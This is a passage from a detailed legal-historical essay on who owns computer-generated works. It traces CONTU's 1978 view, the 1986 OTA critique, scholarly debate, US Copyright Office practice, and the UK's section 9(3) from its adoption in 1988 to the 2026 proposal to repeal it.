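CONTU wrote that experts in computer art, computer music and computer science supported its approach, and named four: Milton Babbitt, a professor of music at Princeton; Kenneth Knowlton, a computer scientist and artist at Bell Laboratories, where Noll had made his pictures; Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and John McCarthy, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford. It did not quote any of them. An artist or composer who worked with computers would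 have had good reason to welcome the tool view, because it recognised them as the author.

Weizenbaum is the only one of the four whom the meeting summaries mention. He sat on a panel at CONTU's eighteenth meeting, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 17 November 1977. According to Mostly IP History, the panel discussed the technology of collecting, organising and delivering information, and its other members included an economist, a university press editor and a Xerox researcher. CONTU cited the opening pages of the transcript for examples of computer animation, so the commissioners learned at the meeting how artists were using computers. They did not attribute any view of authorship to Weizenbaum, or mention doubts from him or anyone else.

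On 8 February 1978 McCarthy sent Keplinger two pages of remarks, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Comments on Ownership of Computer Created Works* (1978). The remarks do not contain the view that independent creation by computers was too speculative to consider. CONTU almost certainly cited them for that view, since the letter it cited has the same month, sender and recipient.

McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, commented on a staff paper of December 1977 and found its considerations "cogent". He then said that creativity was the wrong thing for the law to consider. He argued that copyright should encourage people to produce works and make them available by giving them a property right in the results.

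McCarthy's example was a telephone directory arranged by number instead of by name. The original directory and the program that reorders it are both public. One person arranges to run the program every month, pays for the computer time and storage, and advertises the result. McCarthy thought this person deserved protection against copying, although no creativity had gone into the work. He also predicted that if the law insisted on creativity, people would add spurious creative touches, such as an unnecessary new display format, and courts would have to decide which touches were genuine.

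McCarthy turned to whether a machine could be creative only after this. He thought that "machines can in principle be creative", though this depended on a good definition of creativity, which his field did not yet have. He saw no convincing claim that any existing machine or program was significantly creative.

McCarthy called the issues unsolved and controversial, and his view of existing machines supported CONTU's conclusion for 1978. But he answered the question rather than dismissing it as too speculative, and his answer undercut the idea that a computer is inherently an inert instrument. He also advised CONTU not to require any human creativity, so his views give little support to a rule that required a minimal amount. A right for whoever arranges and pays for the work is closer to section 9(3), which Britain adopted ten years later.

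The letter also helps separate two reasons that CONTU combined. One was that computers had not yet shown independent creative powers, which could change as machines improved. The other was that a computer is always just an extension of human powers, which is more a way of looking at computers than a finding about them. Anyone who later repeated CONTU's conclusion could have relied on either reason.

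### Software gets a statute

CONTU recommended that Congress state explicitly that copyright covers computer programs, repeal the clause that had kept the law on computer uses unchanged, and let people who rightfully held a copy of a program copy or adapt it in order to use it. The majority considered programs human writing and thought their authors needed a way to recover their costs.

General Electric made suggestions about protecting programs as early as 1964. Trade associations for computer manufacturers, data processors and information companies sent witnesses to CONTU, as did individual firms such as Intel. The software subcommittee, made up of Fuld, Miller and Gabriel Perle of Time Inc., drafted the proposal, and a majority of the commissioners accepted it in April 1978.

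Hersey and Karpatkin dissented. Hersey, president of the Authors League, argued that a program in the form that runs on a computer is a machine part, not a piece of writing, because it performs a task itself, while printed instructions tell a person how to do it. He wanted Congress to pass a separate statute for programs because he thought the law should keep the realm of human beings distinct from that of machines in a time of "hurtling and insatiable technology" (quoted by Keplinger). McCarthy was not especially impressed by the argument about machine readers, but he agreed that a special act could work better than copyright.

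Hersey directed his concern at the programs themselves, though it might seem to apply equally well to a tune that a program had composed. The only separate opinions on the computer chapters concerned software, and the commissioners recorded no disagreement on new works.

Congress enacted the software recommendations in December 1980, about two years and four months after the report. It kept close to CONTU's text, but gave the owner of a copy, instead of any "rightful possessor", the right to copy and adapt the program. Levine testified in favour of the House bill and told members that it embodied CONTU's proposals for programs, but he did not mention new works.

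He had no reason to, because CONTU had asked Congress to do nothing about them. The contrast shows that Congress could move fairly fast on computers and copyright when it had a draft and an industry that wanted a law. It does not show that Congress neglected the other problem. Legislators also examined CONTU's two answers very differently. Supporters of the software proposals had to defend them at a congressional hearing, but a recommendation to leave the law alone needed no sponsor or vote.

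### Advice to keep watching

The commissioners wrote that computer science would change how works are created in ways that nobody could predict with any certainty. They recommended that the relevant committees of Congress and the Copyright Office "continuously monitor" how computers affected the creation of works. They said Congress should consider the matter whenever it held hearings on the role of computers in society, and the Office should report to Congress if it found a question that needed legislation.

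This was sensible advice, but it had no deadline, and the commissioners did not say what evidence would show that their answer no longer worked. Photocopying had a stronger safeguard, because the 1976 act already required the Register to review library photocopying every five years, and CONTU told her to begin planning a broader study at once. CONTU also recommended a periodic review of any computer legislation that Congress passed on its advice, but it proposed no legislation on new works, so that review would not cover them.

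CONTU could not follow up the advice because its mandate expired on 30 September 1978. There is no sign that the Copyright Office then set up regular monitoring or sent Congress a report on computer authorship, although its examiners continued to see individual applications. The Office had to report only if it found a problem, so its silence could mean either that officials had looked and were satisfied or that they had never looked. The next substantial review came in 1986 from the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, which disagreed with CONTU.

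## The Office of Technology Assessment disagrees in 1986, and little changes

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get its own advice on science and technology. The agency's analysts usually described options and left the choice to Congress. *Summary, Issues, and Options*, the opening chapter of a later OTA report on software, reports that in 1984 the Judiciary Committees of both houses asked the agency how communication and information technologies were affecting copyrights, patents and other intellectual property law.

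Computer authorship was a small part of the Office of Technology Assessment's assignment. *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986) devotes about four of its roughly 300 pages to works that people make by interacting with computers. The office also had to consider a proposed royalty on blank tapes, which copyright owners wanted and recorder makers opposed, and software producers' requests for clearer protection.

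Several people who had worked on CONTU took part in the study. Arthur Levine, Michael Keplinger and Melville Nimmer attended OTA's legal workshop, as did two lawyers from the Copyright Office, and John Hersey reviewed draft chapters. So the analysts had plenty of opportunity to hear CONTU's views before disagreeing with them.

### The "Minstrel" program

The Office's analysts used the term "interactive computing" for any creative process in which a person and a programmed machine together produce a draft or a finished work. The machine's share varies. A word processor contributes almost nothing to a novel, while a program that summarises articles does work that they thought could count as original authorship if a person did it. Other programs fell in between, such as SYNGEN, which suggested chemical reactions to its users, some of them completely new.

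The analysts invented a lawsuit to show how hard it could be to separate the contributions. In it, a programmer has written a program called "Minstrel", which picks notes at random from the twelve-tone scale and combines them into melodies and chords according to rules. It stores some of these pieces, and a composer listens, chooses one and improves it. The program then incorporates the composer's changes into its rules and starts again, so over many rounds it "learns" the composer's taste.

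The result is a collection called *Etudes for Unaccompanied Computer*. The programmer had let the composer use the machine for free, "to see what it could do", and the two had signed no agreement. The composer leaves the laboratory with the music on a floppy disk, a tape and printed sheets, then licenses the recording to a record company and the score to a publisher, and the programmer sues.

The analysts left three questions unanswered. They asked whether the composer, the programmer or the program was the author of the *Etudes*, and who was the author of "Minstrel" after the composer changed it. They also asked whether the *Etudes* were a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an older one, which normally requires permission from the older work's owner.

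CONTU's rule would have made the composer, who employed the computer, the author of the *Etudes*. The composer would also have passed CONTU's test of minimal creative effort by choosing and revising the music, so the rule is easier to defend here than for a program that needs only a typed command. Authorship of the altered program is harder to settle. The composer wrote no code, but the program's rules now reflect the composer's judgment, which will shape the music the next user of "Minstrel" gets even if the composer is not involved. CONTU had treated a program and its output as separate works, like a novel and its translation, but each round of music from "Minstrel" changes the program that produces the next.

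### Where OTA parted from CONTU

The Office of Technology Assessment called it "misleading" to treat programs as inert tools, as CONTU had. It said that CONTU's comparison with cameras and typewriters assumed that the computer was an instrument, when the dispute was about whether it might be a "co-creator". The office considered it still unsettled whether a programmed computer differs from other creative tools.

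OTA's disagreement with CONTU was narrow. The analysts rejected CONTU's certainty that the author was obvious, but they did not call the computer an author, propose that it own anything, or deny that the user might be the right owner. Another chapter of the report, *Impact of Technology on the Creative Environment*, which is about artists and scientists, describes the new technologies as "new and powerful tools", so OTA had not entirely abandoned the tool view. Both chapters can be right, since a tool need not be inert.

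The analysts adapted a test of machine creativity from artificial intelligence research. Researchers in that field disagreed about much, they wrote, but agreed that the aim was output that people would consider intelligent if it came from a human being. One could similarly ask whether a machine's output would be creative or original if a person had produced it.

This test depends only on the result, so even frost on a window might pass. A painter who made the same pattern would have a copyright. Because the law requires so little creativity, "Push Button Bertha" would probably have passed in 1956. The test does expose a gap in CONTU's reasoning, because a machine could supply what would ordinarily count as expression long before anyone thought it intelligent. But it doesn't help a court choose between the programmer and the composer.

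The Office's analysts knew of only one court case on interactivity, a 1982 appeal about a video game. The alleged infringer argued that the player was a co-author of the on-screen display. The judges disagreed because much of the display repeated itself whatever the player did. The analysts expected that reasoning to weaken as programs gave users more choice.

Their discussion of databases raised a more basic objection. Computers were already compiling figures on electricity use, among other things, without anyone's help, and researchers were working on automatic summaries and translations. In the usual American view, copyright exists to encourage authors, but a program is "indifferent to legal incentives". Protecting its output would turn copyright into a way of securing a return on capital. John McCarthy had recommended something close to that to CONTU. The analysts did not oppose it, but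 they thought Congress would have to decide openly whether it wanted copyright to serve that purpose.

### A problem for later

OTA thought enforcement, private copying and the treatment of software needed attention soon, but it called authorship in interactive works "less ripe for immediate action" because the technology was in its infancy and nobody understood it well. Interactive computing was still mostly limited to pioneering artists who could get time on a powerful machine. OTA wrote that when it became cheap, the legislature or the courts would have to address the question.

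The analysts gave Congress options about institutions, none of which included a rule on who would own the *Etudes*. Congress could do nothing and leave disputes to the courts. The analysts had misgivings about this because judges cannot choose their cases, wait for Congress to clarify a statute, or study the effects of their rulings. Congress could instead give the Copyright Office and related agencies more money and authority, or merge them into a central intellectual property agency that would follow new technology, settle some disputes, and suggest legislation. But a merger would make the Copyright Office and the Patent Office lose touch with the departments around them.

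OTA made one recommendation that did not depend on these choices, which was that the government might start collecting data at once on how people produced and used information. It observed that no agency was set up to do this. The remark was about information markets in general, but it suggests that the Copyright Office was not systematically doing the monitoring that CONTU had recommended.

### Samuelson chooses the user, and Miller defends CONTU

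Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh who had attended OTA's legal workshop, took up the question OTA had left open. Her article *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works*, published the same year, compared the possible owners: the machine, the programmer, the user, the programmer and user jointly, and nobody. She preferred the user, arguing that a machine needs no incentive to produce output and that the programmer already has a copyright in the program and can charge for its use.

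Her 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, restates the case in practical terms. The user already has the output, has noticed that it might be valuable, and is usually the person best able to sell it. Often the user has also edited or rearranged it. Officials and judges will seldom be able to tell whether a person or a machine produced a work, so a rule that depends on the difference will be hard to apply.

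This is a good argument about who should own the output if somebody must, a condition Samuelson herself stated, but it is weaker as an argument about authorship. Someone who possesses a tune and sees that it will sell has not thereby created it. A legislature can simply choose the most convenient owner, but a court that has to find an "author" cannot. Editing the output would give the user a copyright in the edits, but it doesn't quite justify a right to the parts the user left unchanged.

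Samuelson also relies on the user having paid for the software. Users of commercial programs usually have, but in OTA's example the composer paid nothing and the programmer never agreed to any terms. If payment is what settles the programmer's claim, the *Etudes* remain in dispute.

Arthur Miller replied in 1993 in a long *Harvard Law Review* article subtitled "Is Anything New Since CONTU?" He had sat on CONTU's subcommittee on computer-created works, so he was partly defending his own advice. Most of the article concerns software, where he thought the courts had applied ordinary copyright principles successfully. He was similarly confident about computer-generated works, because he thought computer science had not yet produced a machine so intelligent that nobody could identify a human author. If it ever did, he thought the law could deal with real cases when they arose.

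Miller was probably right about the machines of 1993. But of CONTU's two reasons, he relied on the one more likely to become outdated, which concerned what computers could not yet do, so his conclusion would need revisiting once they could. His evidence from software was also less relevant than it seems. Courts had learned to decide whether one firm's program was copied from another's, but they had not had to decide who wrote a program's output. OTA's hard question, whether the author is the programmer or the user, could arise even with quite unintelligent software.

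Scholars continued to disagree. Glasser (2001), in *Copyrights in Computer-Generated Works*, still found arguments for the user, the programmer, the computer itself and various combinations. Boyden (2016), in *Emergent Works*, called the question "a sort of copyright koan", good for training the mind, and said it had not seemed very pressing until recently. In a 2020 column, Samuelson counted a few dozen articles on the question and reported no consensus among them.

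### The manuals of 1984 and 2014

The Copyright Office had revised its examining manual while OTA was starting its study. The 1984 edition required a work to owe its origin to a human being, whereas the 1973 edition had used the term "human agent". Under the 1984 edition, examiners also had to refuse to register works produced by mechanical processes or random selection without any contribution by a human author. The manual's example was linoleum with a pebble pattern that a machine had produced at random and could not repeat.

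The linoleum closely resembles Noll's computer picture of 1963 in that both involved chance, or something that looked like it. The difference presumably lay in the words "without any contribution", since Noll had written the program and chosen the result. A person who contributed something could satisfy the rule as written, but the rule gave examiners no way to decide how much of the finished work that contribution would cover.

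The Office did not change this position in response to OTA's criticism. The next full edition of its manual, published in December 2014, thirty years after the previous one, kept much the same rule. It still required a human creator and excluded the output of a machine that runs randomly or automatically, but it now made an exception where a human author had supplied creative input or intervention. The edition is better known for its examples involving animals, including a photograph taken by a monkey.

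The Copyright Office applied the rule in practice. According to Samuelson's column in Communications of the ACM, it refused to register a colourised version of a black-and-white film because software had done the colouring, and it also turned down a machine-made paint splatter that looked something like a Jackson Pollock.

Congress passed no law on computer authorship, though it was active on other intellectual property questions. Members introduced 54 bills on new issues in the field in 1983 and 1984, and in 1984 Congress created a special form of protection for semiconductor chip designs. OTA turned to other subjects, most of which were already in dispute. By 1992 it had produced reports on patents for living organisms, home copying and software, the last after a House subcommittee asked for help with software protection in 1989.

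OTA warned in 1986 that Congress would need to reconsider within a decade any action it took. The agency closed before that decade was over, in September 1995, after a new Republican majority cut off its funding. The closure resulted from the budget and the majority's view of the agency, not from copyright, but it removed the only body serving Congress that had examined CONTU's answer closely and found it inadequate.

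### Two books by computers

In 1965, Copyright Office staff predicted that applicants would often leave the computer's role out of their claims. But publishers of the first well-known computer-written books stated that role on the covers.

*The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* appeared in 1984 as the prose and poetry of Racter, a program by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter. Chamberlain wrote in the introduction that a computer had written everything else in the book. Jorn Barger, a programmer, disputed this in 1993, arguing that somebody must have prepared elaborate templates for the program to fill in. If he was right, the book had much more human authorship than the publisher advertised.

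*Just This Once* (1993) was a novel in the style of Jacqueline Susann, who wrote *Valley of the Dolls*. The publisher credited it to a computer, "as told to" the programmer Scott French. But French said that the computer had written about a quarter of it, he had written about a tenth, and the rest was joint work. It is unclear how an examiner could have checked those fractions, or how CONTU's analysis would have applied to them.

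Neither credit shows who owned the copyright, because a publisher can print a program's name on the title page and still name a person on the registration form. Susann's estate objected to *Just This Once* because it imitated her, not because of who had written it, and the publisher settled by sharing the profits. Vigderson's *Hamlet II* (1994) likewise set the rights of authors against computer-generated "read-alike" works. The imitated writer had something to lose, whereas the uncertain position of the program's user had not yet caused anyone much loss.

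### Whether Congress ignored a warning

Samuelson suggests that OTA may have offered no answer in 1986 partly because computer authorship was then a "toy problem", with no commercially significant output to own. The evidence mostly supports her. "Minstrel" was imaginary, the two books sold as novelties, and OTA had advised Congress to deal with other issues first. In 2025, a federal judge hearing the appeal of a computer scientist who had named his software as the author of a picture still described the issue as one that recent advances had "made salient" (Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*).

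One exception was the colourised film, which was presumably worth money to whoever applied to register it. Another was the output of programs that laid out circuits on chips or translated code into machine-readable form. OTA mentioned, based on a conversation with the lawyer Richard Stern, that firms were already disputing who owned this output. But a software company and its customer can settle that kind of dispute in a licence, and nobody seems to have asked Congress to settle it.

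The year 1986 also does not mark the end of a revision lag, because OTA did not propose a new rule. Its four pages told Congress that CONTU's answer was doubtful, but gave members who agreed no specific change to legislate.

The Copyright Office required human origin regardless of how capable machines were, so keeping that requirement from 1984 to 2014 looks more like consistency than neglect. CONTU's confidence, by contrast, needed periodic checking. OTA had proposed the modest step of collecting data while little was at stake, but there is no sign that Congress gave the job to anyone.

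## The United Kingdom legislates in 1988 and proposes repeal in 2026

In 1986, the year OTA told Congress that computer authorship could wait, the British government announced that it would make no special rule on the subject. Eighteen months later, ministers introduced a bill with such a rule, which became section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The rule allows a work with no human author to have a copyright and an owner. Few people seem to have relied on it, and in March 2026 the government proposed to remove it.

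### Whitford's committee and the newspaper grids

Sir John Whitford, a High Court judge, chaired the committee that first considered the question for the government. According to Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament, ministers published its report on 3 March 1977, almost seventeen months before CONTU finished. The committee regarded the computer as a tool and saw no need for special treatment. It thought the author of the output was whoever had devised the instructions and supplied the data, often several people jointly. CONTU also saw the computer as a tool, but it named the person who employs the computer as the author. If one person runs a program written by another, the programmer therefore has the stronger claim under Whitford's approach, and the user has the stronger claim under CONTU's.

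The government raised the question again in 1981 in a Green Paper, a document that invites comments before ministers settle a policy. While ministers were still considering it, Whitford had the chance to apply his committee's view as a judge in a dispute over a newspaper game.

The Daily Express ran a prize game in which readers checked the letters on a card against computer-generated grids of letters in the paper. When another newspaper publisher reprinted the grids, the Express's owners sued, and the defence argued that the grids had no copyright because no human had composed them. In *Express Newspapers v. Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), Whitford rejected that argument. He thought crediting the computer was as unrealistic as crediting a pen, and held that the author was the man who had written the programs.

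A pen does not pick letters, so the comparison has the same weakness as CONTU's comparison to a typewriter. The result is easier to defend, because the programmer had set the rules that every grid had to satisfy. Whitford also did not have to choose between the programmer and a stranger who had only run the program.

*The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (Goold, 2021) quotes the White Paper, or statement of policy, that followed in April 1986. Officials listed three possible authors: the program's creator, the originator of the data, and the person responsible for running the computer. After reading the responses to the Green Paper, they found that "no practical problems arise from the absence of specific authorship provisions". Courts would decide as they did for any other work, by asking "who, if anyone" had provided the essential skill and labour. The officials also stated explicitly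 what CONTU's reasoning had implied, that there was nothing to protect if no human had spent any skill and effort.

### What changed before the bill

Lobbying led to the reversal. According to *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), a study based on archival research, lobbyists feared that the Copyright Act 1956 gave computer output too little protection unless a human author had directly controlled its conception and execution. The US Copyright Office had used nearly the same pair of words in 1965. A firm whose machine produced forecasts around the clock might have struggled to name a human author with that control.

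The lobbyists asked for a related right, similar to the protection that British law gave to sound recordings and films. That kind of protection rewards whoever invests in a production and does not depend on creativity. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a recording of birdsong qualifies on similar terms to a recording of music.

Ministers adopted only part of this model. Film law already gave first ownership to the person who made the arrangements necessary for the film, normally the producer, and the bill used the same formula for computer-generated works. But the bill covered literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, which have to be original. It would therefore give ownership to an investor while keeping an originality test designed for authors. That combination caused most of the later problems.

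The lobbyists may have worried too much, since the 2025 study finds that courts have been willing to extend ordinary copyright to highly automated output, which makes section 9(3) less and less necessary. But a firm deciding in 1986 whether to invest in such a system could not have known that courts would do this. It had Whitford's ruling, in a case where everyone could identify the programmer, and a White Paper warning that a work made without human skill and effort would get no copyright.

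### "Anywhere in the world"

Lord Beaverbrook introduced the bill in the House of Lords for the government on 28 October 1987, according to Hansard (1987). The main debate, on 12 November, ran to more than 35,000 words, according to Hansard's *Lords Sitting of 12 November 1987* (1987). Lord Young of Graffham, the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, called the bill the "first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to attempt to deal specifically with the arrival of artificial intelligence. He wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems "with confidence".

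He may well have been right about being first, since the American amendments of 1980 concerned programs rather than their output. But the rule does not mention artificial intelligence, and it also covers programs that are not intelligent in any sense. The government recalled in 2026 that ministers had in mind statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These products were valuable, but their copyright was uncertain.

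The measure was a small part of a large bill. Kenneth Clarke, the minister who presented the bill to the House of Commons on 28 April 1988, said it had 285 clauses and eight schedules and was, as far as he knew, "devoid of any party political controversy" (Hansard, 1988). Speaking of computer-generated works in the same debate, a Mr Gould congratulated the government on "getting to grips with that problem ahead of anybody else in the world" (quoted in Goold).

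Some of the most useful evidence about the rule comes from debates on neighbouring provisions. On 30 November 1987 Lord Williams of Elvel, for the opposition, moved to delete the word "original" from the bill to find out what the government thought it meant. Hansard (1987) records two answers. Lord Denning, a retired judge, thought the idea fairly simple and took it to mean that the author had written the work himself and not copied it. Beaverbrook's more demanding definition required the author to have created the work independently and with enough skill, knowledge, creative labour, taste or judgment to deserve protection. Another peer pointed out that the courts had accepted railway timetables as original, so the standard was not high.

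Later that day the peers discussed who should count as an author (Hansard, 1987). Lord Kilbracken, who had worked as a press photographer, wanted the bill to state that the author of a photograph is the photographer. Beaverbrook refused, because sometimes another person makes the creative contribution, for instance by arranging the scene before an assistant presses the button. He also said that merely mechanical acts, such as developing a film, are not creation, just as a secretary who takes dictation does not create the letter. By that standard, a person who starts a program and waits for the result has probably not created anything.

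Another criticism concerned the formula that the bill borrowed from film law. Lord Morton of Shuna asked whether the producer, the director or the film company makes the necessary arrangements for a film such as *Moby Dick*, and he thought the wording left this unclear. Beaverbrook replied that the approach worked satisfactorily for films. Lord Lloyd of Hampstead had already suggested why, saying it was inconceivable that anyone would make a film without settling the copyright beforehand. Film companies can manage with a vague statutory rule because they have contracts, but the same words would not necessarily work for a program's user who had never dealt with its developer.

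The bill introduced moral rights, chiefly an author's right to be identified and the right to object to unjustified changes to the work. At report stage in the Lords, Beaverbrook moved to exclude computer-generated works from both. He argued, in Hansard's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill [H.L.]*, that moral rights are closely concerned with the personal nature of creative effort, and that the deemed author "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort". The exclusion makes sense on its own, but Beaverbrook had given, perhaps without meaning to, a reason that is hard to reconcile with the government's description of an original work as the product of its author's skill, labour or judgment.

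In 1988 the two statements were still just about compatible. Railway timetables had passed the test, so fairly dull labour could meet it, and a company might have claimed to supply that labour by assembling the data and the machinery. Beaverbrook had said that the deemed author made no creative effort, but he had not ruled out other kinds of effort. Even so, a company that could show enough skill and labour of its own could have argued for ordinary authorship, and might not have needed the special rule.

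Young clarified the investor's role on 2 November 1988, when the Lords considered changes from the Commons. He said that a computer-generated work "by definition, has no human author", and that in many cases its author in law would be a corporate body (Hansard, 1988). The Lords also approved replacing "a computer" with "computer" in the definition, so that it would cover a work made by several machines (Hansard, 1988). The government's 2026 report quotes the definition with "a computer".

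### A weather map and a prompted picture

The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* defines a work as computer-generated if it is "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". If such a work is literary, dramatic, musical or artistic, section 9(3) treats whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the calendar year in which the work was made, because there is no human lifetime to measure from.

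Suppose that in March 1990 a forecasting company's computer takes readings from weather stations every six hours, calculates the lines of equal air pressure and draws a map. Nobody looks at the maps before they go to newspapers. A rival copies one and sells it.

A map is an artistic work, so section 9(3) can apply. A judge would first have to decide whether anyone is the author in the ordinary sense. The company might name its programmer, who chose the symbols and worked out how to draw the lines, and the newspaper-grid case would support that claim. If the judge agrees, the map has a human author and section 9(3) does not apply.

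If the judge decides that no human composed this map, it is computer-generated, and the law treats whoever made the arrangements for it as its author. That is probably the company, which bought the computer, commissioned the program, paid for the readings and set the timetable. The company would have copyright until the end of 2040 but no moral rights, and it would still have to show that the map is original.

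Suppose that in 2026 a woman asks an AI image generator for a woodcut of a lighthouse in a storm, and sells the first picture it produces. She chooses the subject and the technique, while the system determines where the lighthouse stands, how the waves break and where every line goes. If a judge thought the picture reflected her own creative choices, it would be an AI-assisted work with a human author, and her copyright would last for her lifetime plus 70 years. One short prompt is unlikely to be enough to meet that test.

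The picture would then be computer-generated. In the government's view, the deemed author will usually be the person who typed the prompt, so she would have a copyright until the end of 2076. This reading seems the better one because the statute refers to the creation of "the work", and nobody had arranged for a picture of this lighthouse until she typed her request. The system's developer has a rival claim, because building and training an image generator takes far more effort than typing a sentence. The government's reading also gives her 50 years of exclusive rights for very little effort.

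Prompts can be much longer than this, and users often revise them many times. *Dealing with AI-generated works* (Atilla, 2024) argues that earlier writing on section 9(3) had paid too little attention to how such instructions affect whether an output has copyright at all. A user who keeps changing a picture until it matches what she had in mind may go from deemed author to real author. It is hard to say at which prompt this happens, and becoming the real author would add decades to her copyright.

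### A pool game in court

Judges have had few chances to say what "arrangements" means. When Goold wrote in 2021, he knew of only one case that had interpreted section 9(3), *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*. Nova made an arcade game based on pool and accused competitors of copying it. Part of its claim was that each image on the screen was an artistic work.

In the High Court in 2006, Mr Justice Kitchin decided that, if the images were computer-generated, their author would be the game's designer, who had devised how the parts of the game looked, worked out the rules for generating each image, and written the program. The player was not an author, although the player's aim and timing partly determined what appeared on the screen. Nova still lost, because its competitors had taken only general ideas. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2007.

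Goold takes Kitchin's reference to "skill or labour of an artistic kind" as a sign that "arrangements necessary" meant much the same as originality. (Goold attributes the words to Lord Justice Jacob, who gave the appeal judgment, but the passage he cites is Kitchin's.) The phrase does not quite support this reading. In explaining why the player was not an author, Kitchin made two separate points, that the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour and that he had not made any of the arrangements. Kitchin would not have needed both points if he thought the two tests were the same.

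The decision could help an AI developer in a dispute with a user, since it favoured the person who wrote the program over the person who operated it. But Nova's designer had decided what the table, balls and cue looked like, and the player could only move them. The developer of an image generator doesn't decide what a user's lighthouse will look like. OTA had expected this reasoning about video games to weaken as programs gave users more choice, as image generators do.

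### Original, with no author

The "own intellectual creation" test of originality dates from 2009, when the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Infopaq*. Later judgments referred to the author's free and creative choices and "personal touch". In a case about a portrait photograph, one of the court's advisers wrote that the law protects "only human creations", including those made with a technical aid such as a camera. Britain kept this test after leaving the EU. The government cites *THJ Systems v. Sheridan*, a Court of Appeal judgment of November 2023, for the requirement that a work reflect its author's personality and creative choices.

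Goold sets out the resulting problem as a syllogism. Originality requires a human author, and a computer-generated work must be original to have copyright. It must therefore have a human author, which by definition it does not have. If the woman with the lighthouse shows that the picture expresses her own creative choices, she is an ordinary author and does not need section 9(3). If she cannot show this, the picture is not original, and section 9(3) makes her the author of a work with no copyright.

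He considers two possible solutions. One is that Parliament created a new kind of protection, like the one for sound recordings, that does not require originality. The lobbyists wanted roughly that, but Parliament did not write it into the Act. Section 9(3) covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, and the list of protected works has no separate entry for computer-generated ones. Nothing in the Act suggests a right outside copyright either, since the rule sits under the heading "Authorship and Ownership of Copyright".

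"Original" might instead have a special meaning for these works, such as "not copied from anything else", which a computer's output could satisfy. Goold compares this solution to Humpty Dumpty's claim that a word means whatever he chooses. He points out that the Act already uses "not copied" as a separate requirement for recordings and films, and that the courts have not favoured this meaning of "original" for about a century. But it is close to the definition that Denning, an eminent judge, gave the Lords when they were debating the Act. A judge who wanted to keep section 9(3) workable could cite him, though Denning also expected the author to have written the work himself.

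Goold thinks the contradiction has existed since the Act passed, because skill, labour and judgment are also human qualities. The government traces the difficulty to later changes in the test. Beaverbrook's remarks largely support Goold, but the newer test did make things worse. A company could at least point to its labour under the old test, but labour does not help it show the personal touch that the newer one requires.

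The government doubts that a court would hold that section 9(3) can never apply, because Parliament clearly intended it to have some effect. That prediction is sensible, since judges are reluctant to read a statute as having no effect. But they would still have to explain how a work can be original when nobody originated it, and the government admits that this is unclear without case law.

Even if the rule worked, it might not be worth having. Its defenders have mostly praised its certainty. Goold quotes Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar who wanted other countries to adopt the rule because it settles the status of computer-generated works. Goold replies that it has settled very little, and that certainty is no advantage if it extends copyright to works that ought to be free for anyone to use. He sees no evidence of a shortage of these works that copyright could fix, since AI has made them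 cheaper to produce.

The last point is about how the world has changed. In the 1980s, producing a computer-generated work could be difficult and expensive, and a company might reasonably have wanted protection before paying for the equipment. Today an image costs almost nothing to produce. This matches one of the four complaints that Bennett Moses distinguishes, that a rule rests on a premise that is no longer true. The contradiction in the drafting is a different kind of fault, because Parliament could have avoided it in 1988 without predicting the future.

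### Two consultations and a change of default

The government reopened the question in late 2021. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (2022), officials asked whether the rule struck the right balance between encouraging and rewarding investment in AI creativity. In June 2022 ministers decided to keep the rule. They had found no evidence that the protection was doing harm, and they thought AI use was still at too early a stage to judge its effects properly. By the end of that year, the public could use AI systems online to generate pictures and essays.

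The government had looked at the rule and asked for opinions, so it would be unfair to call this neglect. It postponed the decision because it lacked evidence, and it did not reaffirm the rule as right.

The government still lacked evidence in December 2024, when it consulted again on whether to keep, clarify or remove the rule. This time it preferred removal unless the responses showed that the rule was doing some good. Supporters therefore had to show a benefit, whereas in 2022 critics had needed to show harm. Hardly anyone seemed to use the protection, so whichever side had to produce evidence was likely to lose.

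The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 after receiving 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through the government's online system and the rest by email. Most were about whether AI companies may train their systems on copyrighted works, and fewer than half of respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works. Of those who answered online, 78 per cent opposed keeping the protection.

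That figure is a poor guide to public opinion. Most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters from campaigning organisations. The AI companies' reaction is more informative, because they might have been expected to defend a rule that Young had justified as a help to investment in AI. Few said much about it. OpenAI told the government that removing the rule would not affect it, because it and its affiliates "do not claim copyright over generated outputs".

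Other answers supported removal less clearly. About a third of respondents said how removal would affect their own organisation, and 41 per cent of those expected a negative effect. The most common explanation was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. Among those who answered another question, 87 per cent thought the legislation would benefit from greater clarity. Many of the written answers simply repeated that wholly AI-generated works should have no protection, so the figure is weak evidence of support for reform.

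Many respondents opposed the rule because they believed that removing it would spare human creators from competing with machines, but it is not obvious that it would. People could still generate and sell pictures, and would lose only the power to stop others from copying them. An anonymous reviewer had warned Goold that, without copyright, computer-generated works might be so cheap that they undercut human ones. Removal could discourage some producers and lower the price of what the others sell. Respondents offered mostly speculative numbers, and none that would show which effect is larger.

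A few proposed turning the protection into something like the right in a sound recording, with a shorter term of two to ten years. This was close to what the lobbyists had asked for in the 1980s. It would remove the contradiction, because such a right does not require originality, but it would not answer Goold's other objection, that these works do not need a legal monopoly to exist.

### The proposal of March 2026

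In its report of 18 March 2026, the government found "minimal evidence" that anyone was actively using the protection or that it had a material effect on creativity and innovation. The government promised to keep monitoring its use, then proposed to remove the protection "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value".

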